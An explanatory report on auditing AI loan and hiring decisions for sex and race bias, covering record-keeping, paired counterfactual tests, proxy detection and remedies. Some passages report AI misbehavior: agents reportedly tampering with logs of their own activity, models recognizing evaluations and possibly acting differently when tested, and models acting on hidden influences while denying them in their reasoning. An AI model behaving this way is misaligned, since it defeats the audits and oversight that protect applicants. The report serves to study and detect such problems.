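A signature in the log is weak evidence of such a review. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The lender should record what the officer saw, how long the review took and how often officers overturn the model. If officers agreed with the model in all of the last 1,000 refusals, the lender would struggle to show that they did more than sign. The AI Act also requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override an output or stop the system.

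### Some rules discourage collecting the data

A lender usually needs to know which groups its applicants belong to in order to show that its outcomes are justified or that its decisions don't rely on a proxy for group membership. The law often makes it difficult for the lender to get this information.

US lenders must ask about race, ethnicity and sex when someone applies for a loan to buy a home, so that regulators can monitor the results. For most other consumer loans, Regulation B forbids them to ask. If Maria's lender is American, it should not normally have a sex field for her car loan. It may offer titles such as "Ms." and "Mr.", but only if the form makes clear that choosing one is optional. The regulation makes an exception for a qualifying self-test. Otherwise, the lender has to estimate applicants' groups from names and addresses, the practice the CFPB declined to discuss.

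The rule against asking makes sense because an employee who never learns an applicant's race cannot easily act on it. But a lender can store the answers separately for testing, which weakens the case for not collecting them at all. Applicants might still reasonably distrust a lender that asked.

Regulators are also collecting less data on small-business lending. In May 2026, the CFPB stopped requiring lenders to report pricing, reasons for refusal, and detailed categories of race and ethnicity, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. It justified the change by saying that compliance costs could make loans more expensive or harder to get. The change makes it harder for outsiders to notice if lenders give one group vaguer reasons for refusal than another.

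EU data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including data on ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex is not in this category, so a European lender can test for differences between men and women under the ordinary rules. Testing for differences by ethnic origin is much harder to do lawfully.

The AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk system process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough. The provider must record why it needed the data, limit and document access, and not pass the data to others. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The lender's separate test store meets most of these conditions, but the permission covers the provider that develops the system, so a lender that only uses a supplier's model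 may not qualify. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the permission to firms that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk.

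## How can a firm show that the characteristic itself did not affect the decision?

Records can show that Maria's lender never supplied her sex to the model, but showing that her sex had no influence takes an experiment.

### What the records prove

The field list shows what the lender decided to send to the model, and the reviewed code shows that the program sends nothing else. The access rights show whether an agent could have looked up more. The log contains the exact text the model received for each decision.

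These records are convincing only if they match. Each log entry should name the versions of the program, field list, instruction and model used, because a lawyer may have reviewed version 12 of the program when version 14 handled Maria's application. The number of log entries should also equal the number of decisions, since a missing entry could be the one that contained an applicant's sex.

The model must not be able to edit the log. OpenAI reported that agents running on its GPT-6 Astra model had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

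The lender can check for leaks by submitting an invented application with a nonsense word in the sex field, then searching the log, the results of every tool and the requests to suppliers for that word. Finding the word would prove a leak, but not finding it is weaker evidence that there was none, because the search would miss a score calculated from the field.

If everything matches, the lender can show that it did not supply the sex field. Changing that field alone could not have changed the decision, by the noninterference argument. But the lender cannot tell from the records whether the model inferred Maria's sex from her letter and reacted to it. If the lender relied on an instruction instead, its defense depends entirely on the experiment.

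Some US mortgage lenders have to keep such records anyway. Agarwal and colleagues note that Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy home loans from lenders, have issued rules that require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems.

### How to run a paired test

A paired test of the lender's system has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of real loan files, such as 2,000 from the past year.
2. Make two versions of each file, one that points to a woman and one that points to a man, with the same finances.
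3. Run each version through the whole system in a separate conversation, using the prompt and settings that real applicants get.
4. Record the decision, the score and the reason codes for both versions.
5. Count the pairs in which only the man's version was approved, and separately those in which only the woman's was.

Maria's lender has already removed the sex field and the first name, so it has to change the clues in the letters, for example by changing "as a mother of two" to "as a father of two". Some files would not be believable with the sex changed. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of models that rank emergency patients by urgency, left out 22 cases, such as pregnancies and prostate complaints, because changing the patient's sex would make no medical sense.

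Suppose the lender gets these results:

| | Man's version approved | Man's version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's version approved | 1,205 | 15 |
| Woman's version refused | 40 | 740 |

The system approved 1,245 of the men's versions and 1,220 of the women's, a gap of 1.25 percentage points. The whole gap comes from the 55 pairs in which the two versions got different decisions. In the other 1,945 pairs the decisions matched, so those pairs aren't evidence that the system favors men or women.

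McNemar's test uses only the changed pairs. If sex has no effect, a changed pair is the result of chance and is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The lender therefore asks how often 55 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 15. The answer is about once in 1,000 tries. A common shortcut is to square the difference between the two counts and divide by their sum:

(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 11.4

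A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, so this is strong evidence that the system disfavors the women's versions.

The number of unchanged pairs still affects the size of the gap. If the same 55 changes had come from 20,000 pairs, the evidence of bias would be just as strong, but the gap would be only 0.125 percentage points. With 2,000 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points.

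The total number of changed decisions can be misleading by itself. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran 24,024 pairs of resumes, each with one Black and one white candidate, through several models. With GPT-5.4-mini, 1,775 decisions changed, but they split almost evenly, 871 to 904, and the gap was not statistically significant. With Gemma 4 31B, only 547 changed, but they split 193 to 354, and that gap was significant at the 1 percent level.

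### When the same file gets two answers

An even split could mean that race had no effect on GPT-5.4-mini's decisions and the changes were random, or that race helped some candidates and hurt others. To tell these apart, a firm needs to know how often the model changes its answer when the file stays the same.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often six models changed their medical decisions when given exactly the same text. They ran each of 16 invented cases repeatedly. For the main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the decision differed in 8.7 percent of all pairs of runs of the same case. The rate was lowest, at 2.2 percent, for whether to send a patient to intensive care. It was highest, at 17.9 percent, for whether to be cautious about a controlled drug, a decision for which the model had no criteria. The six models' average rates ranged from 2.5 to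 23.7 percent.

A lender should therefore run unchanged files twice as a baseline. But it should not conclude that sex has no effect just because the paired test produces about as many changes as the baseline. Suppose that on a certain kind of borderline file, the model approves the man's version 50 percent of the time and the woman's version 40 percent of the time. In 1,000 pairs, the lender should expect:

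- Only the man approved: 0.5 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 300
- Only the woman approved: 0.5 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 200

Switching from the man's version to the woman's changes the decision in 500 of 1,000 files. Running the man's version twice would also give different decisions in 500 files, and running the woman's version twice would do so in 480. The total therefore looks like noise, even though women's chances are 10 points lower. The difference shows up in the direction of the changes, because 300 go against the woman and 200 go in her favor.

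Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general formula. The expected rate of changes is the average of the two baseline rates plus the square of the difference in approval chances. Here that is 0.49 + 0.1² = 0.50. Because the difference is squared, even a fairly large bias adds few changes, so the lender has to test the direction of the changes.

McNemar's test can miss a bias that favors women on some files and men on others, because the two effects cancel out. The lender can look for this by running both versions of each file many times and comparing the approval rates file by file.

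Random changes also make a small bias harder to find. If chance alone changes 5 percent of decisions, a test with 2,000 pairs will miss a true gap of 1 percentage point about half the time. Detecting that gap 80 percent of the time takes about 4,000 pairs. A lender should choose the smallest gap it wants to detect before it decides how many pairs to test.

The lender can reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer never changed their answer. A model they reached over the internet still changed its answer in 2.3 percent of comparisons. Taking a majority vote of five runs removed 39 percent of the main model's disagreements. However, if real applicants get a single run at the normal temperature, the lender has to test the model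 that way.

If a system really gives the same answer to the same text every time, the lender can conclude from each changed pair that the altered words changed that decision, whatever the overall split.

### What if no decision changes?

Suppose the lender runs 3,000 pairs and no decision changes. Sex could still affect a small share of decisions. If the true rate of changes were *q*, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 pairs would be (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when *q* is about 0.1 percent. The lender can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent. The lender can estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of pairs.

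A lender that decides 200,000 applications a year could therefore still make up to 200 decisions that would change with the applicant's sex. To lower the limit to 0.01 percent, it would need to test 30,000 pairs and find no change in the decision for any of them.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent and resemble the files the lender will receive. Testing 300 files with ten pairs of names each does not produce 3,000 independent pairs, because a file with very strong finances will pass under any name. Bellibatlu and colleagues likewise based their confidence intervals on their 16 cases, not on the 4,320 comparisons they made with the main model.

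A perfect result can also be a sign that the test is broken. If rerunning the lender's unchanged files gives a different result 2 percent of the time, 3,000 pairs should produce about 60 changes by chance. If there are none, perhaps the altered words never reached the model. The firm can check this in the log of both versions.

### Choosing the files and the names

A test on simplified files can miss a bias that appears in real use, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added a company description to their hiring prompts. Sparse files can also exaggerate a bias, as may have happened in the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The lender should therefore test with complete files and the full prompt.

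It also needs enough borderline applications. In the medical experiment, the main model gave the same answer all ten times for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. When the answer is that stable, changing the applicant's sex will rarely change it, so a sample full of easy cases would make even a biased system look fair.

A model can also look unbiased because it does the job badly. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight commercial AI products on resumes and found that some that seemed neutral were only matching keywords and could not properly judge a candidate. The lender should therefore also change something that ought to matter, for example by doubling the applicant's debts, and check that the decisions change.

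The lender can check its test by planting a bias and seeing whether the test detects it. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favor or disfavor particular traits without mentioning them in its reasoning. Their method, which combines paired cases with a check of the reasoning, detected 34 of the 40 planted biases.

If an employer uses names to test for racial bias, those names can also suggest social class, age or religion. If the "Black" names in a test are more common in poor families than the "white" names, a gap in results could partly reflect class. A single name may also have particular associations, perhaps because a celebrity has it.

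Using many names helps with the second problem. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 15 Black and 15 white names in its mortgage test. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) used two names for each group, the minimum for separating the effect of a name from the effect of the group. *EQUITRIAGE* swapped names within a group, for example replacing Keisha with Aaliyah, another name associated with Black women. If these swaps change decisions as much as swaps between groups do, the test has not shown an effect of race.

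Using more names does not solve the problem of class if all the names for one group suggest poverty. An employer can choose names that are about equally common among people with similar education. It can also ask the model to guess each person's income and education from the name alone. Webster did this for sex and ethnicity, and his models were right every time.

### Scores and reason codes

A bias can shift scores without changing any decision in the sample. If the model gives Maria 58 and the man's version of her file 61, both fall below the cut-off of 65. But the same 3-point difference would put a woman who would otherwise score 66 below the cut-off, and it would affect every woman if the lender uses scores to set interest rates. The lender should subtract the woman's score from the man's in each pair and test whether the average difference is zero.

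Comparing decisions on two versions of a file that differ only in the protected characteristic can reveal gaps that ordinary approval rates would miss, because the finances are the same in both. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes a hiring study in which the adverse impact ratio, which compares selection rates between groups, was too imprecise to support strong conclusions. When the researchers changed only names and pronouns, they found that 11 models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than white men, often by a few percentage points.

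Reason codes need a separate test. The lender takes the pairs in which the system refused both versions and counts, for each code, how often it appears only for the woman and how often only for the man. McNemar's test applies to these counts too. Agarwal and colleagues found almost no gap in Mistral-7B's decisions, but when the model refused both versions of a New York application, it gave "Other" as a reason 51 percent of the time for the version from a Hispanic neighborhood and 8 percent of the time for the version from a white neighborhood.

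Testing many codes creates false alarms. With nine codes and 15 groups of applicants, a lender would run 135 tests and, at a 5 percent threshold, could expect about seven to look significant by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, although this makes real differences harder to detect.

### When to repeat the test

The lender should repeat the paired test whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the field list or the settings. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested several models released within about two months of one another in 2026, and their racial gaps ranged from 0.14 to 1.60 percentage points. A lender that switched from one of these models to another could not rely on its earlier test result.

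The hardware a model runs on can affect who gets a loan. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran a language model on two kinds of graphics chip, using a faster and less precise form of arithmetic. Some decisions flipped on each chip, but only 38 percent of those that flipped on either chip flipped on both. These differences rarely changed the overall verdict on whether the model was fair, but they mean a lender may get a different answer when it replays Maria's application from the log.

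Suppliers can change a model or its hardware without telling their customers. The lender can guard against this by running a fixed set of pairs every week, along with some new files in case the fixed set no longer resembles its applicants.

### Models that recognize a test

A model might behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies this because it tests powerful models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网's account of the research.

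A paired test can be unreliable even if the model recognizes both versions as tests equally often. If sex affects the model's decisions less when it detects signs of a test, the gap will be smaller in the test than among real applicants. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that the error can also go the other way, since a model may behave worse when it infers that its actions have no consequences.

It is unclear how much this matters for loan decisions. AISI's 96 percent comes from a safety test, and an ordinary loan file may look less like a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found little effect on models' behavior when they say they are being tested.

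The lender can make its test hard to recognize by sending altered copies of real files through the normal system among live applications, while blocking any decision on a copy from going out. It can also run unaltered copies of last month's files and compare the approval rate with last month's. If the rates differ, the model may be treating the test differently from live applications, but matching rates could still hide a difference in how it treats women and men.

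### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer is not a substitute for running thousands of pairs, though it would be much less work. A model produces its reasoning in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the reasoning lists everything that affected the answer. In the hiring and loan experiments, the models' reasoning often left out race, sex or religion even when one of these had changed the decision.

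In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) show that a model can even deny an influence while acting on it. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, in a prompt where the user said a bet depended on the answer. In one version, an estimate above 40 million would send money to a bad cause and a lower one to a good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million. A summary of its reasoning shows it reaching 48 million and calling this "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". It then kept lowering the figure and finished at 36 million.

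Qwen models more often admitted that they were aiming for the good cause. The giraffe task is artificial, but the researchers also found hidden bias in more ordinary tasks. Coding agents gave higher grades to answers labeled as the work of a more capable model, even though one model had written all the answers. The agents mostly did not mention that the labels had affected the grades.

Mentioning a characteristic does not prove that it affected the decision, either. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related trait in 67.5 percent of its replies, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok often mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Of 30 hidden biases the researchers found in the other models, 17 had no statistically significant effect on Grok's decisions. A lender that read only the reasoning might have rejected Grok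 and chosen a model that mentioned such traits less often.

Newer models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A loan decision takes far less working than that, so a model could weigh an applicant's sex without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

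The model's stated reasoning is still worth searching because it can reveal a serious problem, such as a statement that Maria may soon have another child and stop working. But if the reasoning mentions only her debts, the lender has learned very little about whether her sex affected the decision.

### Can anyone change race or sex alone?

Some philosophers and legal scholars object to the idea behind the paired test. They argue that a researcher cannot change a person's race and keep everything else about them the same, because race affects where people grow up, which schools they attend, which jobs employers offer them and how banks have treated them. By the time a Black applicant asks for a loan, race has already helped shape the income and credit score in the file. Changing the name on the file does not show what would have happened to the same person if they had been white.

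The facts that the test holds fixed may also mean different things for different people. Suppose two applicants both have a credit score of 680, but one had to pay higher interest on earlier loans because of her race. She may have managed her money better to reach the same score, so the two applicants may not be equally good at handling debt even though their files match.

The objection is right about what the test cannot measure. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept part of it, noting that swapping a description tests whether a model responds to the words, not what would have happened if the patient had belonged to another group. But a lender can test whether its model responds to signs of race without imagining a different life for the applicant, because the model receives only the file. If the model approves one version of the file more often than the other, income and credit history can't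 explain the difference, because they are the same in both. This comparison is also close to the legal test for direct discrimination.

Because the test holds income fixed, a good result supports only the claim of no influence, not the claim of no unequal outcome.

Maria's letter shows that the lender sometimes has to decide what "everything else" includes. Changing "maternity leave" to "paternity leave" also changes how long a reader will assume she was away, since fathers usually take less time off. The model might then score the man's version higher because the gap in earnings seems shorter. Stating the same number of months in both versions removes that difference, but a year off is less common for a father, and that may also affect the score. Writing "parental leave" in both and signaling sex elsewhere avoids this, but no longer tests the words Maria used. The lender can run all three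 comparisons. If the result depends on the wording, it should report them separately rather than average them.

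## How can a firm find and reduce proxies?

A paired test covers only the signs of sex that the lender has thought to change, such as a name or a mention of maternity leave. It can't show whether Maria's postcode, income and debts together stand in for her sex, because there is no male version of an income to swap in. To find such proxies, the lender has to look for patterns across many applicants.

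### Predicting the characteristic from the permitted inputs

The most direct check is to test whether a model can predict who is a woman from the inputs the lender permits. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies this way, by training a second model, which makes no decisions, to predict the protected characteristic from all the other inputs. They score this model by its AUC, which here is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen woman a higher probability of being a woman than it gives a randomly chosen man.

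This test can catch combinations of inputs that look harmless one by one. FinRegLab, a US research nonprofit, describes an example in *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). The legal scholar Talia Gillis used mortgage data to predict whether borrowers were Black. A model given ordinary underwriting inputs, which lenders do use, was more accurate than a model given only a form of zip code, which lenders usually exclude as a suspected proxy for race.

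A high score shows that a decision model could reconstruct the characteristic, but not that it does. A low score is reassuring only if the second model is about as capable as the one making the decisions. If a language model reads the applicants' letters, the lender should also use one to guess each writer's sex, because a simple statistical model might miss the clues.

The score is also an average, so it can miss an input that reveals the protected characteristic of only a few people, such as the employment status "on maternity leave". If 2 percent of women and no men had this status, a model given only this field would score 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

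### Checking one input at a time

US lenders already review their inputs individually. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes this process based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Staff typically first ask whether each input has an intuitive link to creditworthiness. Lenders often sort inputs into red, yellow and green lists, where red means forbidden and yellow means someone has to investigate further. They may then check how closely each input correlates with a characteristic such as race.

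An input's correlation with a protected characteristic is a poor guide to whether it is only a proxy, since income can correlate with both sex and repayment. FinRegLab describes a more informative check, in which some firms test whether an input helps with the prediction *within* each group. In the example of the insurer with two postcodes, postcode doesn't help, because each group costs the same in both. It would help if busier roads added $20 to everyone's claims in the second postcode, because the check would then find a $20 difference within each group.

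Sharma proposes a test for inputs that reveal a group at only some of their values. The lender divides an input's values into ranges, for example ten ranges with equal numbers of applicants, and calculates the group's share of each. It flags the input if the share in any range reaches the threshold *T*:

*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*)

Here *π* is the group's share of all applicants. The lender chooses *B*, the strength of evidence it requires, measured as the factor by which knowing the range multiplies the odds that someone belongs to the group. If half the applicants are women, the odds start at 1 to 1. With *B* = 19 they become 19 to 1, so the threshold is 0.95. For a group that makes up 3 percent of applicants, the same *B* gives a threshold of only 0.37.

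A fixed threshold of 0.95 would make proxies for small groups very hard to find. Before the lender flagged an input, it would have to multiply the odds that an applicant belongs to the group by 614 for the 3 percent group, but by only 4.75 for a group that makes up 80 percent of applicants.

Sharma's test would flag the status "on maternity leave", no matter how few women have it. In simulated data, Sharma created an input that indicated membership in a group only in one part of its range. The group made up 20 percent of the population but 78 percent of the people in that part. The input's correlation with the group was 0.02 and its AUC was 0.52, so a lender relying on either measure would probably have approved the input.

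The result depends heavily on *B*. Sharma used US census data to test whether education was a proxy for the category "some other race", which made up 11.7 percent of the sample. Among people without a high-school diploma, that category's share was at least 29 percent after allowing for chance. The lender would flag education with *B* = 3, which sets the threshold at 28 percent, but not with *B* = 19, which sets it at 72 percent.

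Sharma suggests using inputs that practitioners already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points for choosing *B*. That would make reviews more consistent but would also build current practice into the standard. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, so it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

The test does not catch inputs that act as a proxy only in combination. The ten weak clues described earlier would each have a *B* of 2, so all ten would pass even if the lender set *B* at 3. Together, they could still make it almost certain that an applicant is a woman.

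### Comparing decisions between groups

A lender can also compare approval rates between groups instead of examining the inputs. If it approves 60 percent of women and 75 percent of men, the adverse impact ratio is 60 ÷ 75 = 0.80. The US employment regulator has at times used 0.80 as a rule of thumb for when a gap needs attention, but FinRegLab notes that financial regulators have not formally adopted it. Lenders set their own thresholds.

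The same gap can look larger or smaller depending on whether the lender compares refusals or approvals. This lender refuses 40 percent of women and 25 percent of men, so women are 1.6 times as likely to be refused, and the ratio of their approval rate to men's is 0.80. If it approved 96 percent of women and 97.5 percent of men, women would still be 1.6 times as likely to be refused, but the approval ratio would be 0.98. The number of applicants also matters, because with only 40 women and 40 men, chance alone would produce a gap of 15 percentage points or more about 15 percent of the time.

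A ratio of 0.80 does not prove that the lender used sex, since a lender that looks only at income would get the same ratio if 75 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women earned enough.

A ratio of 1 does not prove that sex played no part, either. Suppose the women who apply have stronger finances, and a lender that ignored sex would approve 80 percent of them and 75 percent of the men. If the lender's model marks down women who mention maternity leave, their approval rate might fall to 75 percent. The lender would then report a ratio of 1 while refusing 5 percent of the women because of their sex. A lender could also reach a ratio of 1 by lending to people who are unlikely to repay, which would hurt those borrowers.

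The lender therefore has to consider credit risk when interpreting a gap. One lender in the interviews by Black and colleagues compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and treats the model as low risk if the two are similar. This comparison would catch a model that exaggerates a difference between groups. But it takes the past difference as given, even if some borrowers defaulted because the lender had charged them too much.

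*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) tests for bias by comparing a lender's profits across groups. If a lender makes more money on loans to women than on comparable loans to men, it is probably charging women more than their risk requires. The audit covered a fintech lender's prices, with access to every input in its underwriting model. The results suggested that the algorithm favored Black borrowers and men. This test can't be run on refused applicants, because there is no profit on their loans to compare.

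### When the lender has to estimate who belongs to a group

All these tests require the lender to know each applicant's group, but for most US consumer loans, lenders are not allowed to ask about race. They instead infer the applicant's group, usually with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it based on where the applicant lives.

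Suppose 30 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70 percent are white. The applicant's area is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black people in the country and 1 in every 100,000 white people. The method multiplies 0.3 by 4 to get 1.2, and 0.7 by 1 to get 0.7. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.7), or 63 percent.

The calculation assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each racial group, which is not quite true because relatives often share a surname and live near one another. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a proposed improvement that uses voter files to count how often each surname occurs in each place.

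Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. When each voter was given the most likely label, the method labeled 32 percent of Black voters as white, and 26 percent of the people it labeled Black were not Black.

Errors like these tend to make gaps look smaller, because each labeled group includes people from the other. Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of Black applicants and 75 percent of white applicants. If it confused the two groups as often as the method did in North Carolina, it would measure approval rates of about 63 and 73 percent, a ratio of 0.86 instead of the true 0.80.

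But that assumes the errors are unrelated to the decision. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their zip code, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' on average. Mixing up the groups should have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but with inferred race it was $3.42. The inference method relies partly on location, so it tends to miss Black people in mostly white areas, and premiums also depend on location. For Asian voters, the measured gap shrank from $2.04 to $1.77.

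*STRATA* (2025) cites research on small-business loans in which errors in inferred race biased the measured approval gap by up to 43 percent. A lender should therefore treat a gap based on inferred race as a reason to investigate, and a small gap as weak evidence that there is no problem.

Inferred membership also weakens the single-input test. Sharma gives the example of an estimator that assigns a 90 percent chance to every real member of a group and 10 percent to everyone else. A range in which 95 percent of people are members would then appear to have only 86 percent, so the lender has to lower its threshold to match. Lowering the threshold doesn't help if the lender is testing postcode as a proxy for race, because it used the address to estimate race.

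Lenders have no comparable method for many other characteristics, such as disability. Black and colleagues found that testing mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects several other groups.

### Four ways to reduce a proxy

Suppose the tests show that postcode is acting as a proxy in the lender's model. The lender has four main options.

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | Legal risk in the US |
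|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the input | The model never receives it | Loses what the input legitimately predicts | Low, since only testers use the characteristic |
| Adjust the input | A second model shifts its values so that they reveal less about the group | Some accuracy, and decisions that are harder to explain | Unsettled, since the second model trains on the characteristic |
| Average the characteristic out | The firm predicts costs for each group and charges everyone a weighted average | Prices match each customer's expected costs less closely | Unsettled, since the pricing model trains on the characteristic |
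| Search for a fairer model | The firm trains many models and picks one with a smaller gap | Computing, staff time and sometimes accuracy | Lower if the firm only compares finished models, higher if they train on the characteristic |

A lender that rents a language model can drop inputs from its prompts and compare different models and prompts. To adjust an input or average out a characteristic, the lender needs a model that it can fit. It could still use these methods if the language model only extracted facts from Maria's letter and a fitted formula made the decision.

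### Dropping or adjusting the input

The traditional method is to remove one input at a time, retrain the model, and see how its accuracy and the gap between groups change. Most of the people Black and colleagues asked about remedies said they mainly used this "drop-one" analysis. It worked reasonably well for small models, but in a larger model the remaining inputs can reproduce much of the dropped input's effect.

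In Gillis's experiments, removing race and the ten inputs most strongly correlated with it only modestly reduced the gap in predicted default risk between white and non-white borrowers. Removing more inputs reduced the gap further but made the model less accurate. FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford also tested traditional methods and found that they reduced accuracy with little or no improvement in fairness.

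A lender can sometimes keep part of an input. If it counts every credit history over ten years as ten, it can still tell a new borrower from an established one without distinguishing a 45-year-old from a 70-year-old.

Sharma automates this kind of adjustment. A second model calculates a correction from the applicant's other inputs, and the program adds it to the flagged input. The second model is trained to reduce the group's highest share in any range of the adjusted input while keeping the corrections small. It needs the protected characteristic for training but not for processing new applicants.

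In the census example, the adjustment lowered the highest share from 29 to 16 percent. It kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that the income model would have lost if Sharma had dropped education. Adding enough random noise to education to hide the group equally well destroyed most of education's value to the model.

These figures don't show that the adjustment can make refusals hard to explain. The correction depends on the rest of the file, so two applicants with credit histories of the same length could end up with different adjusted values. If the lender refused one of them for "short credit history", it would be hard to explain why the other's was long enough. The correction also works partly because the other inputs together indicate who belongs to the group. Sharma's method adjusts one input at a time, so it doesn't remove what a combination of inputs reveals.

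### Averaging the characteristic out

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, use the protected characteristic instead of withholding it. They first fit a model to both the characteristic and the permitted inputs to separate their effects, then remove the characteristic by averaging over the groups.

Let *μ*(*x*, *d*) be the expected claims of a customer with permitted inputs *x* who belongs to group *d*. A model that does not receive the group in effect charges

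Σ *μ*(*x*, *d*) × *P*(*d* | *x*),

where *P*(*d* | *x*) is the group's share among customers with those inputs. This is where the proxy enters, because that share differs between postcodes. The discrimination-free price uses the same weights for everyone, usually the group's share of all customers, *P*(*d*):

Σ *μ*(*x*, *d*) × *P*(*d*).

In the example of the two postcodes, each group makes up half of all customers. The price in both postcodes is therefore 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $200 = $150, instead of $120 in the first and $180 in the second.

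In that example, dropping the postcode would have given the same result. Averaging is better when the postcode is also relevant in its own right. With the extra $20 for busier roads, the averaged prices are $150 and $170, so the insurer still charges for the roads without charging for the group. If it had dropped the postcode, it would have charged $160 everywhere.

This price does not guarantee equal outcomes, and Lindholm and colleagues don't intend it to. In the example with busier roads, group B would still pay $12 more on average because more of its members live near those roads. Under this price, the low-cost group also pays for part of the other group's claims.

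To fit an ordinary model this way, the insurer must know the group of every past customer, which is often impractical. Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that can also learn from customers whose group is unknown. It receives only the permitted inputs, produces one price for each possible group, and learns to predict the group where it is missing. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when all the groups were known. When many were missing, it did much better than an ordinary network trained only on the complete records.

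### Searching for a model with smaller gaps

Training a model involves random choices, so a firm that trains the same kind of model twice usually gets two slightly different models. They may be equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that some of these models will therefore have more unequal outcomes than others. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that firms should have to make a reasonable effort to find the ones with less unequal outcomes.

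Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for when to stop such a search. It responds to skeptics who object that the search could go on forever. Under the rule, a firm keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in the gap is worth more than the cost of another model. If the models are independent random draws, the chance that the next one beats the best of the first 60 is about 1 in 61. Hays and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on the expected improvement from another model, which holds with high probability no matter when the firm stops. The firm could show this limit to a court as evidence that it had searched enough.

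They tested the rule on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The difference in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20 percent from one model to another, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 percent. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. Each model cost about $0.00004 to train.

A lender should expect less from its own search. These models used samples of only 3,000 records, and models fitted to millions of loans would cost more and probably differ less. The smallest gap in the test data is also likely to be partly due to chance, so the lender should measure that model's gap again on new files. The rule covers only one fixed training procedure, so a different procedure could still do better. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing several kinds of model as well as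 variations of the same kind.

A firm can also make a small gap one of the goals of training, as adversarial debiasing did for the southern European lender described earlier. In its own tests, FinRegLab found that automated methods, including this one, reduced gaps more than traditional methods and lost less accuracy. It cautions that researchers still need to check whether the improvements last when economic conditions change.

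The search can achieve more if the firm is willing to give up more accuracy. Some firms in the interviews by Black and colleagues trained thousands of models and chose the fairest whose performance was within 1 or 2 percent of the best. Others accepted no loss. One interviewee pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it, and asked why they couldn't accept the same loss to reduce a gap. The business side usually made the final decision and could reject the fairer model.

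### Who may see the characteristic?

All of these remedies require knowing, or at least estimating, who belongs to which group, which is the information the lender built its decision system not to receive. The solution is to separate testing from deciding, as Maria's lender does with its test store.

Many US lenders separate their staff in the same way. One team builds the model without access to demographic data, and a second team tests it. This makes it harder for anyone to use race or sex in a decision, but it can also make proxies harder to fix. An engineer told Black and colleagues that model builders weren't allowed to see the results of a failed test, so they had to change the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The testers had to spend a lot of time learning how a complex model worked.

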